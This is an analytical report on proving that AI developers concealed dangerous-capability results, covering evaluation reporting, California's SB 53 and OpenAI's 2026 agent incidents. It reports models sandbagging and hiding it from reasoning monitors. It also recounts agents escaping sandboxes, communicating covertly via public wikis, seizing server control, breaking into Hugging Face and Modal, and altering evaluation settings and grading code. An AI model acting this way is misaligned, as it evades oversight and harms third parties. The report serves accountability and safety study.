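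Investigators also need to know which version of a product the model attacked. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. It broke in after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. If the log had stopped at hour 29, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that nobody had shown the model breaking into the real product.

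### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a set of 100 hacking tasks, and its safety framework requires stricter safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of them. On 3 March, its staff give a checkpoint one attempt at each task, without tools, and it solves 12. On 10 March, they give the same checkpoint hacking tools and up to ten attempts per task, and it solves 58. The system card, published on 2 April, reports that the model "solved 12 of 100 tasks, well below our 50% threshold" and leaves out the second run.

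The change in settings must have caused most of the difference between the two runs, because their results are too far apart to be explained by luck. If the tasks are a fair sample of hacking problems, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 20% for the first run and about 48 to 67% for the second. (Both intervals use the Wilson formula, which OpenAI uses for some of its own error bars.)

Repeated attempts alone could have produced much of this rise. If the model had a 12% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve about 72% of the tasks within ten attempts, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model will never solve some of them. Still, an investigator should find out how much of the rise came from the tools and how much from the extra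 attempts.

Both numbers are accurate, but the card is probably misleading. By comparing the 12 with the threshold, the company implied that it had no other relevant result. In fact it had one from a more realistic test, since real attackers have tools and can try again. The card therefore looks like a half-truth, which can support a securities-fraud claim.

It still does not prove that anyone believed the model had crossed the threshold. The framework does not specify the settings, and staff may have always understood it to mean one attempt without tools. The second result is also close enough to the threshold that staff could honestly disagree about whether the model crossed it. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 58 or more tasks about 7% of the time. Whoever wrote the card may also never have seen the second run.

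The answer would have to come from what people wrote to each other between 10 March and 2 April.

| What the investigator finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A tester writes to the launch manager, "58 with tools, so we're over." The manager replies, "Keep it out of the card." | Knowledge, and probably intent to mislead |
| A draft card has both results, and the edit history shows who deleted the second | That person knew of it. The reason is still unknown |
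| A memo of 12 March explains why the threshold applies to single attempts | Honest disagreement, though the card should probably have mentioned the dispute |
| The same memo, written on 20 April after a journalist asked questions | Perhaps an excuse made up later |
| Nobody outside the testing team opened the results | Poor management, with no obvious person who lied |

The first of these would be very strong evidence, but Mark Forkner's messages at Boeing also looked damning and a jury acquitted him.

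### How the gap could be innocent

The example assumes that both runs used the same checkpoint. If the 58 came from a version three weeks older, the company could truthfully say that it had released a different model. Developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse dangerous requests, to learn what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. These versions do not always score higher. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35. An investigator therefore can't work out the released model's score from another version's, and has to test the released checkpoint.

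The tasks may be contaminated, meaning that their answers were in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws in browser software, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. In the invented case, suppose solutions to 30 of the tasks were online before the model was trained, and the model solved 28 of those. It would then have solved 30 of the other 70, or 43%, which is below the threshold.

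If a developer blames a bad result on contamination, the claim is easy to check with new tasks. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws, so the concern raised by the old score was justified even though the score itself was unreliable.

A test can greatly understate what a model could do with better tools or more attempts, a difference testers call the elicitation gap. Much of the gap depends on how many tokens, or small pieces of text, the model is allowed to read and write. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated length of hacking tasks that the best models could reliably finish from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. In one simulated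 attack on a company network, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. In another study, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that this required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

Evaluators can have an honest reason to set a low token limit. AISI wrote that its 2.5-million-token cap "artificially lowers success rates", but kept the cap so that it could compare models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that, without the elicitation behind it, a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration.

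Testers can also give a model more help than a real attacker would have. In some of the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, with automatic feedback on whether each was right. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually knows when a break-in has worked. It would be much less realistic for biology, where someone following a model's advice on growing a virus might not learn for weeks that a step was wrong. In the example, the company would have a better defence if its second run had relied on help that no attacker could get.

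A company may give a model a high danger rating because it cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI did not state that Astra met the Critical threshold until the system card of 3 September. It still treats Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution, after the model passed three of four indicative thresholds, and says laboratory studies may change that rating.

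An internal message from 6 August that called Astra "Critical" would therefore prove that staff were worried, but not that they knew Astra had the dangerous capability. A developer would still have misled the public, even without being certain, if it had privately concluded that it could not rule out a capability and then said that its tests gave no cause for concern.

### When the model recognises the test

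A developer can also be wrong about its model's capabilities because the model behaves differently during testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote during one evaluation, "Possibly this is a clue for a policy test." The report also describes experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

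Newer models notice tests more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. At one setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. This awareness matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability, because a model that notices a hacking test may still do its best to hack.

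Sandbagging is the bigger problem for measuring capability. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The monitor caught nearly all of the older model's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but doesn't show that it does so unprompted.

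Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 by having a model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from partly trained versions. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this check depends on the model revealing its plan in its visible reasoning. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it. The Astra results make that assumption harder to defend now, though it was perhaps fair in early 2026. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model and agreed that the risk was very low, but suspected that some undesirable behaviours had gone undetected. It recommended a deeper study of test awareness.

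Psychologists test for faked impairment by checking whether a person scores worse than chance. Guessing on a four-option quiz gets about 25% right, so someone who gets 5% right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tend to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. The test would also have missed Astra, which scored 68.9%, far above chance.

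A better approach is to compare a model's scores on the same questions under different labels. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because nobody may know the model's true ability. The study therefore started with harmless questions that a model had already answered correctly. It then gave the model a motive to do badly on dangerous-capability tests and presented the same questions as such a test. A drop in the score would be hard to attribute to ignorance. An investigator could change the label in the same way, without supplying the motive, and see whether the score fell.

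A developer whose model sandbagged an evaluation could publish the low score in good faith. That defence would be weaker if its own staff had written that they could not reliably detect sandbagging. The developer would then have good reason to mention that limitation next to the score, as OpenAI did for Astra.

### Deliberately weak tests

Companies have ordinary reasons to run small tests, since big ones cost money and delay launches. A deliberately weak test can amount to wilful blindness only if somebody already thought the model probably had the capability.

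Dated settings files can help show whether a company weakened a test after seeing a strong result. Suppose they show a limit of 50 million tokens per task in February, when the model solved 31 of the first 50 tasks in a trial run, and a limit of 2 million from the next morning. The change was probably innocent if the company cut the limit on all its tests that week because it was short of computing power, but if it cut only this one, it should have to explain why. A company that sold customers runs of 50 million tokens would also struggle to argue that a 2 million limit made the test realistic.

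The choice of question format can also hide an improvement, even unintentionally. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of a virology test in OpenAI's report on o3. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the test, later had them identify every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. This is not evidence of concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. It would suggest concealment if a company had seen the second pair of scores and then switched to the easier format.

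### Re-running a preserved checkpoint

If the developer kept the checkpoint, an investigator does not have to take its word for any of this. In the invented case, independent testers could do the following:

1. Confirm that they have the right file, by comparing its hash (a short code that changes if the file does) with one recorded at the time.
2. Repeat the first run with the original settings. A score near 12 would suggest that they had rebuilt the test correctly.
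3. Repeat the second run, and see whether the score is near 58.
4. Change the token limit, the tools and the number of attempts one at a time, and add new tasks in case the old ones were contaminated.

Investigators should first test the model using only tools that existed in March. Better tools often bring out more ability from the same model, and a company cannot have hidden a result that nobody could have obtained at the time. A second round of tests with current tools would show how dangerous the model is now, which matters to regulators but is weak evidence of what the company knew.

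A re-run can prove that the capability existed and show how easy it was to find. If an ordinary tester got 58 in an afternoon, the company's claim that it never suspected anything would be less believable, though it could still be true. The re-run cannot show who read the results in March.

Testing the model through its public service is a poor substitute, because developers update models after release. OpenAI notes that the comparison scores in its Astra card may come from updated versions of older models and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

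Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to let OpenAI review its report before publication. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An investigator would need the right to publish findings that the company disliked.

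### What the public record leaves out

Almost none of the records in the invented case would normally be public. Reed and colleagues checked reports on three models from the spring of 2025, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a reporting standard called STREAM. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. None of the three included an example test question, full details of elicitation, or a specific result that would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI's report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another.

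Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The public could not have learned this from Google's chart, although Google had written nothing false.

Checking the developer's report against STREAM would expose several of the gaps in the invented case. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the exact version tested, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, results under alternative conditions and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. They also warn that reporting only tests with safeguards switched on makes a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. The standard covers the quality of the reporting,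 not the quality of the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more pointed question, whether the developer evaluated earlier versions of the model and did not report the results.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why they considered a model safe given its strong results on biology and hacking tests. Other reports were late or missing. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes how OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model "frontier", and how Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card weeks after the model. A missing card harms the public and leaves an investigator with no statement to prove false.

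Vague safety frameworks cause a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many commitments used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. The 50% threshold in the invented case is clearer than many real ones, but it still left room for argument about the settings.

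Companies' grades from outside assessors have since diverged. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers, and gives failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A company with a good grade could still have hidden a particular result. Concealment may even be easier to prove against such a company, because one that discloses more has made more statements that someone can check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to argue for disclosure about models that companies use only internally.

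Outsiders can also hold evidence of what a company knew. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, so METR could compare it with the public version (METR, 2026).

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests several levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the highest, a developer would hand over full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts. At the lowest, it would only answer yes or no to questions such as whether any internal run had produced a conflicting result. The lowest level would demand less of the developer and reveal no secrets about hacking or biology, but it would still help a great deal in cases like the invented one. If an executive who had read about the 58 signed a "no", the investigator would have a plainly false statement from a named person and would no longer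 need to argue about what the system card implied.

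## GPT-5.3-Codex and the ban on false safety statements

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first public accusation under that law. The group relied mainly on OpenAI's safety framework and the model's system card, both publicly available on the company's website.

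### What California prohibits

The law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The rules that matter most here are:

- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its models pose, or about how it manages that risk.
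- No large developer may make such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with," its own safety framework.
- A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

The bans on false statements exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions, so a sincere belief with no reasonable basis would not protect it. The state does not have to prove intent or recklessness, which makes this a much easier case to win than fraud. The exemption covers only statements, so if a company honestly misread its framework and broke it, good faith might excuse what it said about complying but not the breach.

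The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. If a developer lied about a model that helps human thieves steal $200 million, the lie might therefore not count as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

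Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The statute does not specify how to count violations when one sentence stays on a website for months. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer could break the ban without facing a fine under it.

### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's argument, which runs as follows:

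1. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity.
2. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for such models. These are meant to stop a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides its abilities.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards in place when it released the model.
4. OpenAI therefore broke a framework that California law requires it to follow.

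Nobody disputes the rating. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence of High ability but could not rule it out. The model was OpenAI's first to pass all three of the company's hacking thresholds, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model.

OpenAI also nearly conceded that the safeguards were missing. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and wrote in the card that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

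The dispute is over what the framework required. In a note added to the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

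The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, and California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI centres on a later break-in at another company. No court has yet decided which reading is right.

### Both readings against the text

The disputed words are in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each row lists a capability threshold, its associated risk and the safeguards the company will require. Other parts of the document are also relevant to the dispute.

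| Passage in the framework | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| The safeguards column for High cybersecurity requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project |
| The risk column describes models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI |
| Staff choose safeguards by first identifying plausible ways the harm could happen in a particular deployment | OpenAI |
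| A model's lack of autonomy is listed as one possible argument that it is safe from misalignment | OpenAI, if it made the argument in a Safeguards Report |
| A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model is High in any category | Probably the Midas Project |

The separate entry on autonomy weakens OpenAI's reading. If that entry applies to autonomous models, as its heading suggests, it already covers an autonomous model with High hacking ability. If the requirement in the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little, and courts usually prefer a reading that leaves no clause redundant. The cybersecurity row also attaches conditions to other safeguards, such as limiting one to "external deployment", so its drafters could easily have added a condition about autonomy.

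Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The commentator Zvi agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Both wrote after the dispute had begun, so an outsider's reading from April 2025, before the dispute, is more useful. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but added "probably". That is close to the Midas Project's later reading, though with some doubt. The Midas Project's reading seems better, but OpenAI's is arguable.

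OpenAI's reading also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for that. The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is that the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks. However, OpenAI wrote in the same card that its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led benchmarks of autonomous work.

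Zvi argues that OpenAI should have assumed the model was capable of long-range autonomy because the company could not show otherwise. The framework does not require that assumption for long-range autonomy, which is listed as a subject for research with no fixed threshold. But OpenAI did make the same assumption about hacking, and an investigator could reasonably ask why it was less cautious about autonomy.

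The question came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review. Those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the break-in does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

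### What an investigator would look for

The published documents are fair evidence that OpenAI broke its framework but weak evidence that it lied. In the system card, OpenAI disclosed the High rating, the limits of the monitoring, the lack of a good autonomy test and the reading of the framework it relied on. Readers could work out the Midas Project's objection from the card, so it would be hard to call the card misleading on this point unless internal records contradicted it.

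Those records should show when OpenAI adopted its reading. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. The framework commits the company to documenting reports to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning, so an investigator would know what to ask for. A memo from the summer of 2025 that limited the requirement to autonomous models would be strong evidence of good faith. If staff had instead planned to build the safeguards and dropped the plan in January because the safeguards would not be ready for the launch, the ambiguity would look like an excuse.

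A breach could have begun before the model's launch, although SB 53 did not apply until January. The disputed requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, and the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its own training. An investigator would need to find out when staff began using the model widely and when OpenAI first had reason to think it might be High.

The state would also have to establish which document was legally binding. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a new document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's framework under SB 53 and describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes go beyond the law. The new framework's middle tier for hacking repeats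 the old High threshold almost word for word, but OpenAI attaches no specific safeguards to it and promises only "appropriate safety mitigations".

The claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not following its Preparedness Framework would probably fail if that document was not OpenAI's legal framework in February. A false statement about following the document could still be illegal, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The state could also quote OpenAI's description of the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

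### Other laws that a false safety statement can break

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and amended it in 2026 to follow California's more closely. The version legislators first passed prohibited only knowingly false statements. The amended act has a ban and a good-faith exemption like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027, so it could not apply to the GPT-5.3-Codex launch.

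| Law | What the enforcer must show | State of mind | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | No intent needed, but good-faith, reasonable statements are exempt | California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | Much the same | New York's Attorney General |
| FTC Act | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | None | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
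| Main securities-fraud rule | A misleading statement, important to investors, connected with buying or selling securities | Intent or recklessness | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors and, for wilful violations, prosecutors |

Since a 1998 case against the web-hosting company GeoCities, which settled without admitting a violation, the FTC has treated false statements in privacy policies as deceptive. It could treat false statements in a safety framework the same way, but it would have to show that they mattered to customers, few of whom read such documents. A claim that the company repeated in its advertising would be easier to challenge. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can get an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

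Securities law can bring much larger payments. Investors sued Alphabet, Google's parent company, over a flaw that had exposed user data on its Google+ social network. They alleged that an internal memo had warned that disclosure would bring regulatory scrutiny, and that Alphabet then told investors its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let part of the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. Investors could make much the same argument against an AI developer that described a hacking risk as hypothetical after its own tests had found the capability.

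Most AI cases under securities law have concerned AI-washing, in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do rather than concealing it. In 2024 the SEC found that the investment adviser Delphia had falsely claimed to use clients' data in its AI, and Delphia paid $225,000. In January 2025 the SEC found that the restaurant technology company Presto had claimed its drive-through system removed the need for human order-takers, although people still handled most orders. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

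These cases are easier to prove than concealment, because an investigator can check whether the claimed system exists or count the orders that people took. Concealment also raises a problem with investors, who might see a powerful hacking model as good news. OpenAI's own framework would help to answer that, because it requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Hiding a Critical result would therefore mean hiding a reason to stop work on a product.

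### Whether the ban rewards silence

Zvi objects that SB 53 punishes OpenAI "for having a good initial set of commitments" and for being honest about not meeting them. A company with a vaguer framework and a thinner system card would have given the Midas Project nothing to compare. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Securities law has a similar weakness. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected investors' claims based on Hewlett-Packard's ethics code because it considered the code's promises aspirational.

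SB 53 limits what a large developer can leave out. The developer must publish a framework that addresses ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, and must summarise its risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new frontier model. Omitting an important result could therefore itself break the law. The law restricts vagueness less, because the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. OpenAI's May document shows how general such a description can be. Anthropic likewise keeps a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its voluntary safety policy.

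Johnston answers that the law requires very little, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it whenever it likes. OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition before the launch, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. It would have faced some criticism, but probably not a legal dispute. On this view, the law penalises companies for leaving a promise in place after they have stopped following it, which seems fair.

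The fines are so small that they weaken both the objection and the law. Zvi writes that he would not delay a release by a single day to avoid them if they were the only concern. A company that thinks the same way has little reason to say less about safety, but it also has little reason to keep its promises.

The objection is strongest about catching violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers (some of whom the law protects) and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Auditors with access to internal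 records could have examined a secretive developer as closely as an open one.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen their security. That would cover dangerous behaviour before a release, but developers would still do the monitoring themselves.

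## OpenAI's undisclosed agent incidents of 2026

In a series of incidents between May and July 2026, some of the agents OpenAI was training and testing reached other people's websites and servers. Agents are models that use tools and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and OpenAI ran thousands of them at a time. These incidents were harder to assess than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which concerned public documents, because assessing them required knowing what OpenAI's staff had seen its models do and how long the company waited to tell anyone.

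### What the agents did, and who knew

Most dates for events inside the company come from OpenAI's August technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Willison (2026) summarised outside researchers' timeline for the German wiki in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

| What the agents did | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned |
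|---|---|---|
| From 12 May: used an internal software server as a message board, and by 26 May reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this in late May | 6 August, in an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference |
| 11 May to 2 July: posted thousands of messages on a German wiki and other sites | Unclear. Some staff may have known in June, and officials knew by August | 4 September, from outside researchers. OpenAI acknowledged it the next day |
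| 26 June to 4 July: took administrator control of the software server | Alert on 27 June, takeover discovered on 5 July | 6 August |
| 8 to 13 July: got onto the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
| 9 to 13 July: broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing service | During its July review | 28 July, from a Modal executive |
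| 13 to 19 July: attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to a cluster of computers | Alert on 19 July | 6 August, with more detail on 26 August and in November |
| Dates not published: unauthorised activity involving more than 100 organisations | During a review that followed the Hugging Face break-in | Early October. OpenAI had notified the organisations by 26 September |

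OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it. The quick admission is weaker evidence of candour because Hugging Face could probably have identified OpenAI on its own. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

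OpenAI was slower to disclose incidents that outsiders could not see. It discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over its software server, and it described this publicly a month later, in the talk covered by Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The break-in at Modal's customer became public when Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed it to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

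Details were still emerging in November, when Zvi's *AI #195* quoted OpenAI as saying that on 19 July five agents had run commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the same message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its hacking evaluations two days later. By 11 July, agents were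 running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July response. By OpenAI's account, one team knew about the message board in May and the responders knew in June, but the people in charge in July did not. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the SAIC case, a plaintiff could not combine what these groups knew to show that the company had a guilty mind. An investigator would start with the file on the 27 June alert, to see who had written about the message board and whether anyone reopened the file on 5 July.

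A fair number of OpenAI's researchers may have known about the general pattern. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside investigators OpenAI invited in after the break-in, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that several OpenAI researchers told them the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to the company (Blumenthal, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee's remark is second-hand and gives no dates, but an investigator could find the researchers and question them under oath.

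There is also good evidence that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found stolen credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and that OpenAI then realised its own agents were responsible. OpenAI probably would not have approached Hugging Face with these questions if it had been covering up the attack.

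OpenAI published two accounts of the warnings on 26 August. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the blog post it says that they "should have". The blog post's wording would help a plaintiff more, but both accounts support a claim of negligence much better than one of concealment.

### How outsiders traced the wiki to OpenAI

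*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September) reported that agents had turned DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers, into a message board, where they posted answers to timed tests and tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Four researchers, working as the Nightingale collective, had found the messages in late August without any company records, while searching the internet for signs of AI agents.

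The researchers started with the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then received more than 15,000 within weeks, though other counts are as high as nearly 20,000 posts. The researchers used the history to rebuild pages that a moderator had deleted. The edits came faster than people could type and dealt with narrow questions typical of AI tests. This was good evidence that AI agents had written them, but it did not establish whose agents they were.

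The agents' names and the server logs suggested a link to OpenAI but did not prove one. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 different names that agents gave themselves over six weeks. About half referred to the company in some way, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type that name into a wiki. The server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies.

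The logs also showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees. This was the strongest evidence, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for them to keep returning to a forgotten German programming site. The clues were convincing only in combination. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September.

Other investigators soon found more sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed findings from six individuals or groups, who had found identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same obscure questions across sites, some about cancer rates in Iowa. One researcher counted 18 new sites, and the Nightingale group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the researchers thought these agents were separate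 from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Outsiders could investigate these incidents because the agents had written to other people's servers. They could not have discovered an alarming score on a biology evaluation that OpenAI kept internal.

### When OpenAI learned of the wiki

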